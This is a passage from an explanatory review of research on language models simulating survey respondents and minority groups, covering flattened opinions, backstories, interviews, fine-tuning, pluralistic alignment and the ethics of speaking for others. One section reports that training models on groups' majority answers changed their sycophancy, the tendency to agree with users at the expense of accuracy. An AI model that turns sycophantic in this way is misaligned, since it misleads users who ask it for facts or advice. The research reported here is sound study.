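Fewer distinctive words may only mean that a model failed to recognize the identity. For one of the surnames that the researchers used to signal a Black American, a model produced "Mr. Jeanbaptiste, a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris". This persona avoids stereotypes about Black Americans but doesn't represent them.

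The survey results give some reason for this worry. The models also answered 100 Pew questions, and the researchers measured how far the answers were from those of the real groups. For OLMo 2 7B, which came closest, the average distance was 0.14 with most prompts and 0.12 when the interview format stated the identity explicitly. With names, it stayed at 0.14 in all three formats. So although names made the self-descriptions less stereotyped, they did not make the opinions more accurate.

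The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. On average, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse than random answers, which would have had a distance of 0.25. Llama put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88% of cases. The survey test left out non-binary and Middle Eastern people because the Pew data do not identify them.

### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely, so it might restore dissenting views. Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 at temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. At 1.0 and 1.2, its answers contained fewer unusual words and word pairs than people's. At 1.4 they contained as many, but much of the text was nonsense. The answers still varied less than people's on the other three measures.

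Suppose, for example, that a model's next word is "support" with probability 98.9% and "oppose" with probability 1%, and the remaining 0.1% is spread evenly over 100,000 words that make no sense there. At a temperature of 1.4, "oppose" rises to about 3%, but the nonsense words together rise to about 16%. A higher temperature makes all the unlikely words more probable, and far more of them are nonsense than expressions of disagreement. Even without the nonsense words, "oppose" would reach 30% only at a temperature of about 5.4.

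### Asking for a distribution

Newer methods ask the model for the range of answers it expects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, in which a researcher prompts the model for several answers and a probability for each, and software then picks one according to those probabilities. For a survey question, a researcher can ask the model what share of a group would choose each option.

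A model may be able to describe how opinions are distributed and still fail to reproduce that distribution when it answers repeatedly. The experiments in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) included 100 combinations of a persona and an opinion question, each run 50 times. In 57% of the combinations, the model gave the same answer every time. About 46% of the personas' pooled answers would have had to change to match Pew's results. The model's descriptions of the distribution were more accurate, even on the 25 questions where they were worst.

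*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated people often cluster on one answer. In 85% of cases, the most common answer among independent personas had a share more than 15 percentage points higher than in the distribution the model gave when asked directly. The clustering was most severe when one answer looked like the rational choice, but it also occurred with matters of taste, such as food. The 85% figure compares two sets of model output, so it doesn't show which was closer to real people's answers.

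Rewording the persona prompt does much less. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer the same questions as each of 500 personas. The usual prompt asked for whatever was "typical and plausible" for someone with the persona's characteristics, which might discourage rare answers. But eight answer options still went unchosen, whether the prompt dropped that phrase or told the model that such people differ. When the prompt asked for the probability of each option instead, every option received some support, and the average error with the usual wording fell from 9.35 to 4.59 points.

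Asking a model for a distribution of answers addresses flattening but gives it no new information about a minority. If the model sees a group as an outsider would, its distribution will reflect that view. Chen and colleagues found that asking for probabilities also didn't reliably reduce exaggerated differences between groups. And because the method doesn't simulate individuals, it can't show whether the people who oppose one policy also oppose another.

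### Backstories written by a model

Another approach keeps the individuals and gives each a life story. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, had models write the stories themselves:

1. A base model (one without post-training) receives the request "Tell me about yourself" and writes a first-person story. The researchers collected about 10,000 of these.
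2. The model reads each story and answers questions about the narrator's age, race, education and so on. The researchers repeat the questions to estimate probabilities, because a story may not settle them.
3. For each real respondent in a survey, the researchers multiply the probabilities that a narrator has the respondent's traits. If these are 0.8 for age, 0.5 for race and 0.9 for education, the product is 0.36. The respondent gets the story with the highest product.
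4. The researchers add the respondent's actual traits to the story, and the model answers the survey with all of this in its prompt.

The stories contain details that no list of traits would include. One narrator, in their sixties, recalls their mother buying red roses the day before payday, when the narrator would rather have had bread and milk. Such details could reduce flattening because they differ from story to story. Writing in the first person might also make the model's output more like text written by group members. Moon and colleagues used base models because post-trained ones wrote short, evasive stories and then answered as unfailingly helpful people.

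The table shows results for Llama 3 70B on a Pew survey about medicine and food. A lower distance means a better match. The last column shows the distance between two random halves of the real respondents, which is about as close as a simulation could get.

| Group | Best short description | Backstory | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.250 | 0.233 | 0.063 |
| Other racial groups | 0.323 | 0.311 | 0.094 |
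| Aged 18–49 | 0.229 | 0.200 | 0.077 |
| Aged 50–64 | 0.258 | 0.242 | 0.092 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.318 | 0.303 | 0.102 |

Backstories brought simulated answers closer to real ones for every group, but helped most for the groups the model already simulated best. The distance fell by 7% for White people and by 4% for "other racial groups", so the gap between them grew slightly. These differences are small and come from a handful of questions, and "other racial groups" combines people who may have little in common.

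The overall improvement was not consistent either. With another model, Mixtral 8x22B, the freely written backstories gave less accurate results than a short biography on two of the three surveys.

Moon and colleagues acknowledge that members of minority groups get poorer matches because fewer stories suit them, and suggest generating extra stories for these groups. That would provide more stories to choose from but give the model no new information about the groups. The model is also used to infer the narrator's race, so a story might count as a Black person's because it fits what the model associates with Black people.

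Later work has made the stories longer. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), the model produces each story by answering a series of interview questions instead of a single request, and another model checks the answers for consistency. *Anamnesis* (2026) turns the method into an open-source tool with a searchable collection of backstories. Researchers can use it to balance a simulated sample by demographics, but those demographics are still the model's guesses about invented narrators.

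### Interviews with the people being simulated

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used real life stories instead. They had 1,052 Americans talk for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked about subjects from childhood to policing and followed up on the answers. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put that person's whole transcript into the prompt and told the model to imitate the person.

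The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always repeat their own answers. In the original experiment, the interview-based simulations matched 68.85% of participants' answers, while participants repeated 81.25% of their own. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, compared with 0.71 for simulations based on age, gender, race and ideology.

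The researchers initially reported that interviews also reduced differences in accuracy between racial and ideological groups. A 2026 revision of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5, only partly supports this. It compared the demographic prompt with interviews, survey answers and a combination of the two. The survey data left out the questions being predicted.

The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-simulated groups. The last column shows the difference between groups in how consistently people repeat their own answers.

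| Groups compared | Demographic prompt | Interview and survey | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 | – |

The improvements for ideology, education and income are substantial, since the remaining gaps are no larger than those in people's own consistency. For race, however, the gap between the best- and worst-simulated groups was 1.8 points wider with interviews alone than with the demographic prompt. Adding survey answers narrowed the gap so that it no longer differed significantly from the one with the demographic prompt.

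Overall accuracy was 69.4% with interviews and about 61% with the demographic prompt, though the second figure comes from a subset of 200 participants. Interviews therefore probably made simulations of the worst-simulated racial group more accurate too, but by less than for the best-simulated group, which widened the gap.

The extra information also made the model rely less on stereotypes. The researchers compared each simulated answer with the real person's answer and with a prediction based only on age, gender, race, ideology and party. When the personas were based on a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves, the simulations agreed with the demographic prediction more often than with the real person, by 15.6 points. With interviews and surveys, they agreed more often with the real person, by 3.6 points.

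Some of the lost variety also returned, with the standard deviation of simulated answers rising from 70% of the real one with demographic prompts to 87% with interviews and surveys. But this measures spread across the whole sample, so it doesn't show whether the model recovered disagreement within Black or low-income groups. GPT-4o, the older model, lost little of this spread even with demographic prompts, which suggests that newer models don't automatically produce more varied answers.

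Park and colleagues find that the transcripts directly contain the answers to about one survey question in ten, and that models can infer the answers to another four in ten. For example, a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much of a transcript is therefore not directly useful for any particular question, and an interview about fashion may reveal little about someone's views on exercise.

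Three of the researchers later cofounded the startup Simile, and a fourth holds shares in it. They disclose this and say that they collected and analyzed the original data before the company existed. The revision came afterwards, but it reports the less favorable result for race.

### Earlier answers and digital traces

Survey answers are much cheaper to collect than interviews, and Park and colleagues found them just as useful for predicting answers to other questions in the same survey. Surveys worked better on attitudes, while interviews worked better on topics such as work and religion. In the profile-shuffling test, however, models followed the group label more than a respondent's eight earlier answers, which may have been too few to outweigh it.

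Companies often have other records of people, such as their purchases. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* tests whether personas built from these records improve simulations of demographic groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read each person's record, wrote a description of the person and guessed their demographics. For each group, the researchers chose the 30 personas most confidently guessed to belong to it and averaged the answer distributions that the model gave for them.

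Personas built from sources such as film reviews, shopping histories and answers to unrelated surveys rarely did better than a prompt with a single label, such as "You are Male". When the model received only that label on a Pew survey about gender, 13.0% of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real group. The figure was 16.0% with personas from shopping histories and 17.6% with those from film reviews.

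One reason is that Claude often guessed people's demographics wrong, so women's personas could end up in simulations of men. Where the true demographics were available, using them to assign personas reduced errors in every comparison. Giving Claude the true demographics while it wrote the personas had mixed effects. Some personas then focused on those attributes instead of the person's interests and habits, which resembles caricature.

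Answers from the survey being simulated were much more useful. The researchers built personas from 80% of the questions in the General Social Survey and predicted the other 20%. They repeated this with three different selections of questions:

| Selection of questions | Error with one label | Error with survey-based personas |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13.1% | 11.1% |
| Second | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Third | 16.9% | 15.3% |

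The improvement was largest for groups with the fewest respondents, whereas backstories improved simulations of White people more than those of other groups. This is the most encouraging result for small groups among these remedies. But these groups were categories of a single attribute, such as an income bracket or a region, and weren't necessarily minorities. The researchers didn't test combinations of attributes, such as Black women over 65.

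### Training on groups' answers

Unlike a prompt, which affects only one answer at a time, further training changes the model itself. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) introduced SubPOP, a collection of survey questions paired with different groups' answers. Each training example links a group to its members' opinions, which ordinary web text rarely does. The method therefore targets the cause Wang and colleagues proposed for misportrayal.

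The training also addresses flattening because it teaches the model how a group's answers are distributed. Training on SubPOP brought models' predictions 32% to 46% closer to real distributions than the best alternatives did. These figures are averages, so they don't show whether small groups gained as much as large ones.

Imam's European model also learned from published group results, without records of individuals. On new questions from the kinds of survey it was trained on, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have had to change to match the real ones. Using each country's overall answers for all its groups would have given an error of 5.6%. The trained model therefore did better than this simple method, which the leading models in Ratto's study had failed to do.

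The trained model lost its advantage on a separate test with new questions. Its error was 4.7%, compared with 3.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, which had only a few examples in their prompts. A developer may therefore do better by giving a strong general model some relevant survey results than by training a smaller model.

Training on individuals' answers can improve more than group averages. In the 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5 27B, on participants' responses and measured eight distortions, including lost variety and attitudes that follow ideology too closely. Training closed a median of 28% of the gap between the demographic simulation and real people when the model received only demographics, and 69% when it also received interviews and survey answers. But training can also reduce variety. In economic games, the trained models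 made the same choice for nearly everyone.

### Relations between answers

A simulation can get the frequency of every answer right and still combine answers in ways that nobody in the group does. Suppose half of a minority group wants only more religious schools and the other half wants only more secular ones. If a model picks each simulated person's two answers independently, it will correctly show 50% support for each policy, but a quarter of its simulated people will want both and another quarter will want neither.

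Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested a related problem using the World Values Survey. They compared Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, with OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 with separate add-ons for different groups. OpinionGPT's developers trained each add-on on Reddit posts rather than survey answers, using a forum where members of one group, such as Germans, answer questions.

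The models answered 193 questions as ten groups, including women, conservatives, Germans and Latin Americans. For almost every group, OpinionGPT matched real people's answer frequencies more closely than Phi-3 with a persona prompt did. Persona prompts removed disagreement within groups, while OpinionGPT often exaggerated it, giving answers that varied more than real people's.

The researchers then tested whether the groups' answers were related in the right way:

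1. They calculated each group's average answer to each question with ordered options.
2. For every pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between the ten groups' averages. It is high if groups that score high on one question also score high on the other.
3. They compared these correlations with those in the real survey, using a second correlation. A score of 1 would mean that the same pairs of questions go together in both.

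| Source of answers | Single questions | Broad topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Real averages shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| Two halves of the real survey | 0.999 | 0.997 |

OpinionGPT did worse than persona prompting on this test, even though its answer frequencies were more accurate. Neither closely matched the real survey. Williams and colleagues suggest that training a separate add-on for each group may let the simulated groups diverge, while a persona prompt uses the same underlying model for all of them.

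These correlations compare groups' averages, so they don't show which opinions go together in an individual. The ten groups are mostly large, and OpinionGPT's weaker results for older people and the Middle East may reflect who writes on Reddit. Training on survey answers might better preserve how an individual's opinions go together. In the revised interview study, the trained Qwen model came closer to people, but didn't match them, on measures of how individuals' answers are related. The researchers measured those relations across the whole sample, not within a minority.

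### Why minorities benefit least from these methods

The methods that add reliable information about a group get it from the group's members. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. A sample the size of theirs, like an ordinary poll, includes few members of a small minority. They also recruited too few people without a high school degree, who made up 2.3% of the sample instead of the intended 10.6%. People whom surveys rarely reach are likely to be missing from survey-based simulations too.

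Extra interviews could correct this. Removing 80% of each transcript at random lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so on a fixed budget, many short interviews might be more useful than a few long ones. However, that test shortened transcripts of full interviews, and an interview planned to last 24 minutes might produce different material. All the interviews were also in English.

Members must also agree to this use of their words. Park's participants consented to academic research only, so nobody may use their interviews to build a commercial product. A detailed life story is harder to anonymize than a row of survey answers, especially when few people share the narrator's religion or disability.

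A researcher who interviews 100 blind people to build a simulation already has their accounts of their views. The simulation can extend these accounts to questions the interviewers never asked, and the researcher can test it by asking the same people some of those questions. But the simulation can't supply the views of blind people who differ from everyone interviewed.

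## Whether steering a model can deliver pluralism

Better data can make a model's simulation of a group more accurate, but many developers also hope to use steering to build a single AI system that serves people who disagree with one another. Researchers call this aim pluralistic alignment.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three things that a pluralistic model might do:

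- Overton pluralism: the model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism: when a user specifies a culture, a value or a school of thought, the model gives an answer consistent with it.
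- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

These three kinds of pluralism treat a small minority very differently. Suppose a group makes up 2% of a country, and its members hold a view that nobody else shares. A model that matches the country's distribution gives that view in one answer out of 50, so most users never see it. An Overton-pluralistic model might present it, but Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could set a minimum level of support, and a 5% minimum would exclude it. A steerable model can give the view whenever someone names the group, which makes steering attractive to people who worry that minorities will be overlooked.

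Sorensen and colleagues also warn that steering by broad attributes risks stereotyping people and losing the nuances of their views. Current models do not match populations by default either. In nearly every comparison the team ran, post-training moved a model's answers further from people's. For Google's Gemma, the distance from Japanese survey answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51, where 0 means identical distributions.

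A claim of pluralism also has to specify whose views count. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism they pursued and the people they compared a model with. Nine papers steered models towards demographic subgroups, and five tried to match subgroups' distributions. Four dealt with Overton pluralism for a whole population, but none did so for a subgroup, so Wu and Bodhwani found no test of whether a system presents the range of views within a minority.

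### The case for steering by identity

The argument for steering a model with identity labels depends on four premises:

- The group has a view to express.
- Naming the group brings that view out of the model.
- The model renders the view faithfully.
- Someone with a legitimate claim to do so chooses the labels.

If all four hold, a city council could consult any minority by typing its name.

### Whether a group has a view to express

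Some groups are nearly unanimous on some questions, but shared characteristics often predict little about what people think. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses Korean survey data in which respondents chose their top two options from a list of eight or nine. Two people of the same sex, age group, education level and region chose the same pair 4% to 8% of the time, compared with about 3% to 4% if they had picked at random.

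Wu and Bodhwani conclude that demographic labels are most defensible when used to define a population and check how a model treats it. They advise against assuming that a label stands for a single group viewpoint.

Some training methods treat a group's most common answer as the view of the whole group. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of replies to Pew survey questions. In each pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for a different one. If 45% of a group chose A, 40% chose B and 15% chose C, every pair would teach the model to prefer A, even though most of the group chose something else. Zhao and colleagues wanted a chatbot that takes one position per conversation, and they don't claim to reproduce the variety of views within a group.

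### What a label brings out of the model

A label can only select a view that the model has already learned. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) offers the hopeful hypothesis that pretraining gives models distinct value profiles for different populations. If so, steering mainly means finding the right profile.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of a group label alone. They steered four small open models towards 13 American groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status, then asked them new questions on which the groups' most common answers differ. The table shows how often a model gave a group's most common answer when steered towards that group and when steered towards a different one.

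| Method | Steered towards this group | Steered towards another group |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Label in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Training on the preferred replies | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| Training on preferred and rejected replies | 40.6% | 28.0% |

The label made a difference of about 2 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the best training method. That method used thousands of replies based on members' survey answers, so the improvement came largely from information they had supplied. Even then, the models missed the group's most common answer about 60% of the time on these questions. Larger models might respond better to a label. But the 13 groups are mostly large and have plenty written about them, and smaller minorities could be harder to simulate.

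The same amount of training also improved the models' match with some groups more than others. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled the gap. They initially matched men better than women, but their match with women improved about three times as much and ended up closer.

Training also changed how the models behaved on tasks unrelated to the survey. Zhao and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, using prompts that revealed nothing about the user's identity. One test challenged the model's answers to factual questions, and another asked about personal conflicts in which the user was at fault. The effects differed between groups and often went in opposite directions on different measures, so an average would hide many of them. Steering a model to represent a group's opinions could therefore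 also change how it responds when users ask for facts or advice.

### Consulting models trained on community text

If a label retrieves so little, a developer can supply text that a community has written. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, trained six small language models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. A large model then consults these community models without any further training of its own. Each community model comments on the user's question, and the large model uses the comments in one of three ways:

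- For Overton pluralism, it summarizes all the comments in one answer.
- For steerable pluralism, it selects the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its answer on that.
- For distributional pluralism, it calculates the probability of each answer separately for each comment, and the software averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population.

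Suppose three communities make up 40%, 40% and 20% of a population, and their comments lead the large model to support a policy with probabilities of 90%, 30% and 50%. The weighted average is 0.4 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%. A community with a 2% share can change the result by at most 2 points, however strongly its members feel.

The system covered 68.5% more of the relevant values than the alternatives did on average. Its results for steering towards demographic groups were more modest. ChatGPT's match with each group's most common survey answer rose from 53.1% to 56.4%. For Llama 2 13B the average rose from 44.8% to 50.8%, but the score for racial groups stayed at 46.6%. The gains were largest for political parties, as one would expect from models trained on political media.

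A developer can add another community model when a group is missing. On a survey covering many countries, the original system improved the match by 25.8% for the United States but only 9.3% for Nigeria. Feng and colleagues then added a model trained on descriptions of African cultures, which brought the answers for Nigeria and Kenya 6.7% closer to the surveys. This is some evidence that adding a model can reduce such a gap, though a single model for all of Africa is very broad.

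Adding a model for a minority community doesn't guarantee that its comments reach the user. On average, the large model's final answer reflected only 51.2% of the community models' comments, and about a third of its sentences contained material that no community model had supplied. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be hard to collect enough text from a community, and that the method has further problems with people who belong to several groups.

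Later work has changed different parts of this design. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) organizes viewpoints by role instead of by community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several perspectives, so a separate model is no longer needed to merge the comments. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes showing users distinct voices that they can contest.

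Separate voices would at least stop a summary from dropping a minority's comment. But they are only as accurate as the models that produce them, and a single model that presents every perspective must have learned those perspectives in training.

### Simulated citizens in South Korea

Jang and colleagues tested whether current models portray groups' views faithfully. They simulated 640 South Koreans, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group, education level and region, and each had a written life story. Each simulated person answered eight questions from two national surveys by choosing between two positions. Four questions were about the environment and four were about the country's low birth rate. The researchers mainly used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol and repeated the survey with five other models.

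The share of a simulated group that chose a position differed from the real share by an average of 29 percentage points. The gap was at least 21 points for every group. On several questions the personas were almost unanimous. For example, nearly all of them preferred more flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of real people.

The researchers then compared groups in pairs, such as men with women. In 110 comparisons, the simulation matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and produced 10 ties, which is about as good as guessing. Many of the real differences were small enough to have arisen by chance in the survey, but the simulation did no better on the 39 differences above 5 points, matching 14 and reversing 19. None of the other five models matched more than 51 of the 110.

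The demographic facts brought the overall averages closer to the real ones. Averaged by question, the gap was 41 points without a persona, 30 with the four facts and 31 with the full life story. But the facts did not get the differences between groups right. The personas also lacked variety. On the original questionnaire, two personas with the same four characteristics chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people.

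Most of these groups are large, and none is an ethnic, religious or sexual minority. The study therefore shows how poorly models can represent even well-documented groups, but it doesn't measure how well models would represent smaller ones.

### What deliberation did to disagreement

People sometimes change their minds after hearing others, so Jang and colleagues also had the personas debate. Each room had six personas, three on each side, and each persona spoke once in each of three rounds. After every round, the researchers privately asked each persona which position it preferred. In a control condition, called a sealed monologue, the same personas spoke the same number of times but saw only their own earlier statements.

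The table shows results for GPT-6-sol. All rooms started at 50%, and the last two columns give the average number of personas as a percentage. The eighth question is missing because too few personas chose one of its positions to fill a balanced room.

| Position | Real survey | Simulated survey | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment before growth | 68% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
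| Use stronger environmental penalties | 54% | 43% | 42% | 33% |
| Adapt to climate change before switching energy sources | 70% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Fund renewable energy before recycling technology | 51% | 12% | 25% | 24% |
| Expand childcare support | 58% | 79% | 93% | 97% |
| Give families tax benefits instead of cash | 56% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Ease income limits on housing loans | 53% | 98% | 95% | 93% |

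Disagreement mostly disappeared. On six of the seven questions, the even split became a clear majority, always for the side that most personas had chosen in the survey. Rooms also tended to end with a similar balance of opinion whether they began evenly split or unanimous.

Debate contributed little to this, since the monologues produced nearly the same results. In five of the six models, the average difference was less than half a persona per room. Debate did have some effect on individual rooms, mostly on the question about penalties, where the personas were most divided.

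The opposite failure was also easy to produce. When the first prompt restated a persona's position in one line, almost none of the GPT-6-sol personas changed sides, compared with about half without the reminder. Judges rated the justifications in these debates as highly as those in the debates where positions shifted. A thoughtful-sounding transcript is therefore no evidence that any persona was persuaded.

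The researchers also built 498 personas, each with a party preference, from the records of real people surveyed for a 2017 deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Among the real panelists who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0% at first and 59.2% at the end. Simulated support started between 29% and 89%, depending on the model, and ended below half in every model after debate.

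However, the personas usually got the direction of group differences right. Where two groups' actual support differed by more than 5 points, the models correctly identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Party is strongly associated with views on nuclear policy, so this success may not extend to labels with weaker links to a question. The models' estimates of each group's support were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

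Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments for people to examine rather than to represent a public. That would serve Overton pluralism better than distributional pluralism. But the surveys record opinions without the reasons for them, so the researchers could not test whether the simulated arguments resemble the ones real groups make.

### Who chooses the labels

Even if a model portrays identities faithfully, someone has to decide which ones it will represent. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may want to forbid some attributes, and that the selection can be arbitrary. Feng and colleagues warn that hateful fringe communities could also seek representation by adding a model of their own. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced a dataset of people's differing preferences, treats steering as an intermediate step and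 doesn't recommend steering towards every preference.

These limits concern which groups a system allows. A different problem arises when a researcher picks a label for someone else. A blind, conservative grandmother may consider her blindness irrelevant to her views on immigration. A researcher who mentions only her impaired vision in the prompt assumes that it is relevant, without consulting her.

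### Random personas and star signs

Researchers sometimes name identities in prompts only to get more varied answers. Wang and colleagues tested whether this variety requires sensitive labels such as race, gender, age and disability. They asked models to reply to a friend who was moving to another planet, list possible harms of an app for renting other people's personalities, and give opinions on technology in therapy.

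The alternatives to sensitive labels were political leanings, Myers-Briggs personality types, star signs and random personas written by crowdworkers. One random persona had a cat named George and liked chicken and rice. For each kind of prompt, the researchers collected 99 answers, 33 from each of three personas. They also collected answers without any persona.

They measured coverage, meaning how many different kinds of answer a set contains, in three ways. Two used embeddings, one to measure how much space the answers filled and the other to estimate how many distinct answers there were. The third counted how many of the options on a five-point scale appeared in the answers.

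All four models could reach their highest coverage without sensitive labels. Random personas usually gave the highest coverage, except with Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, for which star signs and personality types did well. Prompts without a persona generally gave the lowest. Answers from random personas often included irrelevant details about the persona, which gave them an advantage on one measure, but the overall result did not depend on that measure alone.

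Nobody has good reason to think that Geminis and Scorpios hold different views on therapy chatbots. The star-sign results therefore show that a model can give varied answers even when the labels carry no information about people's opinions. When answers vary with racial labels, that alone is not evidence that they are based on any information about those groups.

Wang and colleagues combine this result with an argument about essentialization, which means treating an identity as a fixed trait that determines what someone thinks. Sorting answers by race or gender can suggest that the differences between groups are innate, and the models' language could strengthen that impression. GPT-4 opened answers as a Black woman with "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey", and answers as a White man with "Hey buddy". If other prompts produce as much variety, researchers who use identity prompts take this risk for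 no benefit. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* also lists essentializing identities among the mistakes researchers make when they replace people with models.

The argument is strong for general brainstorming but doesn't cover every use. Someone looking for ways an app could harm blind users needs ideas about blindness, which prompting with a star sign won't supply. Wang and colleagues make an exception for such cases, where identity matters to the answer, but then the answers also need to be accurate. The experiment compared prompts only with one another and did not measure whether people who read the answers came to see groups as more different.

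### Speaking for others

The moral objection to simulating minorities is older than language models. In the early 1990s, the philosopher Linda Alcoff argued that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and whether listeners believe them. When privileged people speak for less privileged ones, they can reinforce the hierarchy they hoped to challenge. Alcoff thought it could still sometimes be right to speak for others, since people who stay silent can abandon those who need support. She asked speakers to examine why they are speaking, how their position affects what they say, and what effects their words will have.

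Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice describes a related wrong, done to people as sources of knowledge. In one form, listeners give a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice. A council risks this when it trusts a simulation of disabled residents over the residents themselves. In another form, a society lacks the concepts that people need to understand and explain their own experience. A model trained on that society's texts may reproduce this gap, because it has learned few words for experiences that few people have written about.

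The objection has precedents in work on disability. Wang and colleagues cite studies that used blindfolded sighted people instead of blind people. Someone who has just put on a blindfold lacks the skills of a person who has been blind for years, and so moves and solves problems differently. Similarly, relatives and caretakers of autistic people, who may have meant well and known them closely, have often pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma has received little attention.

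*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) compared 193 people's stereotype ratings of 50 identity groups with ratings by five open models. The models rated historically marginalized groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than the people did, and privileged groups more positively. On average, the difference between human and model ratings was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline calculated from the human ratings alone.

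The researchers introduced the Fidelity Parity Ratio to check whether models were equally accurate for different groups. All five models fell below a threshold of 80% for disability, race, nationality, language and socioeconomic status. The threshold resembles a guideline in American employment law, under which a group's hiring rate may be a sign of discrimination if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate.

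These figures show unequal accuracy, which can contribute to epistemic injustice but is not the same thing. The models judged groups from outside and did not speak as their members. The human raters may also have hidden their harsher opinions, which would account for part of the gap. Such ratios also can't show whether a decision-maker listened to a simulation instead of a person, which is the wrong in Fricker's first form of epistemic injustice.

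### Where limited use is defensible

Wang and colleagues accept that using a model may be preferable when a study would expose participants to distressing material, when human participation would cost too much, or when the model only supplements people.

Labeling hateful messages is a plausible case of the first kind, because members of the targeted group would otherwise have to read many insults about themselves. For this task, asking a model to estimate the group's average judgment looks more promising than asking it to answer as a member. But the wish to protect people can also become a reason to exclude them. Some members may prefer to do the labeling because they want a say in what a filter removes, and a developer could ask them whether they do.

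*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes an approach to pilot studies in which researchers use simulated results only to choose the most promising ideas, which they then test on people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) partly supports this approach. In an experiment on how people judge the accuracy of political headlines, some models reproduced the direction of the human results, but models were unreliable on the size of effects and on how much those effects varied between groups.

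Simulated pilots are safer for testing whether a question is confusing than for deciding whether a minority's views differ, because a pilot that misses a real difference may end the research. If a simulation wrongly shows blind and sighted people agreeing about a product, the company may never ask blind people, and nobody will discover the mistake. A false lead wastes time, but the later human study can correct it.

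The hardest case is people whom researchers cannot recruit. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites scholars who propose simulating elites, small minorities and other hard-to-reach groups. If a group would otherwise be ignored, even a rough simulation might prompt someone to consider its needs. But researchers who cannot recruit a group's members also cannot check the simulation against them, and accuracy for other groups is weak evidence of accuracy for this one.

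Validation is also often too shallow to support these uses. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reviewed 52 empirical papers that use simulated answers. Only the average answer to each question was checked in 35 of them, while 11 also checked how the answers were distributed, and 6 compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions. Most of these papers could therefore have missed it if dissenters had disappeared from the simulated answers.

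### If the simulation were perfectly accurate

If a model gave exactly the answers that each member of a minority would give, including the dissenters, it would not misportray or flatten the group or distort group differences. The inequality that Khan and colleagues measured would also disappear. The essentialization objection would weaken, because readers would see members disagree as much as they do in life. But if a researcher sorted the answers only by race, readers might still conclude that race explains them.

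The question of who chooses the labels would remain, as would the objection to excluding people, which Wang and colleagues say would persist even if models overcame their technical limits. They cite a warning that cheap prediction will make it seem increasingly expensive to let people decide for themselves. Even if a model could predict every vote, few people would accept its forecast in place of an election, because voting gives citizens power over the result as well as recording their preferences. A public consultation gives participants less of this power, but they can still object to the question, raise a subject the council left out, or change their minds when they hear the plan.

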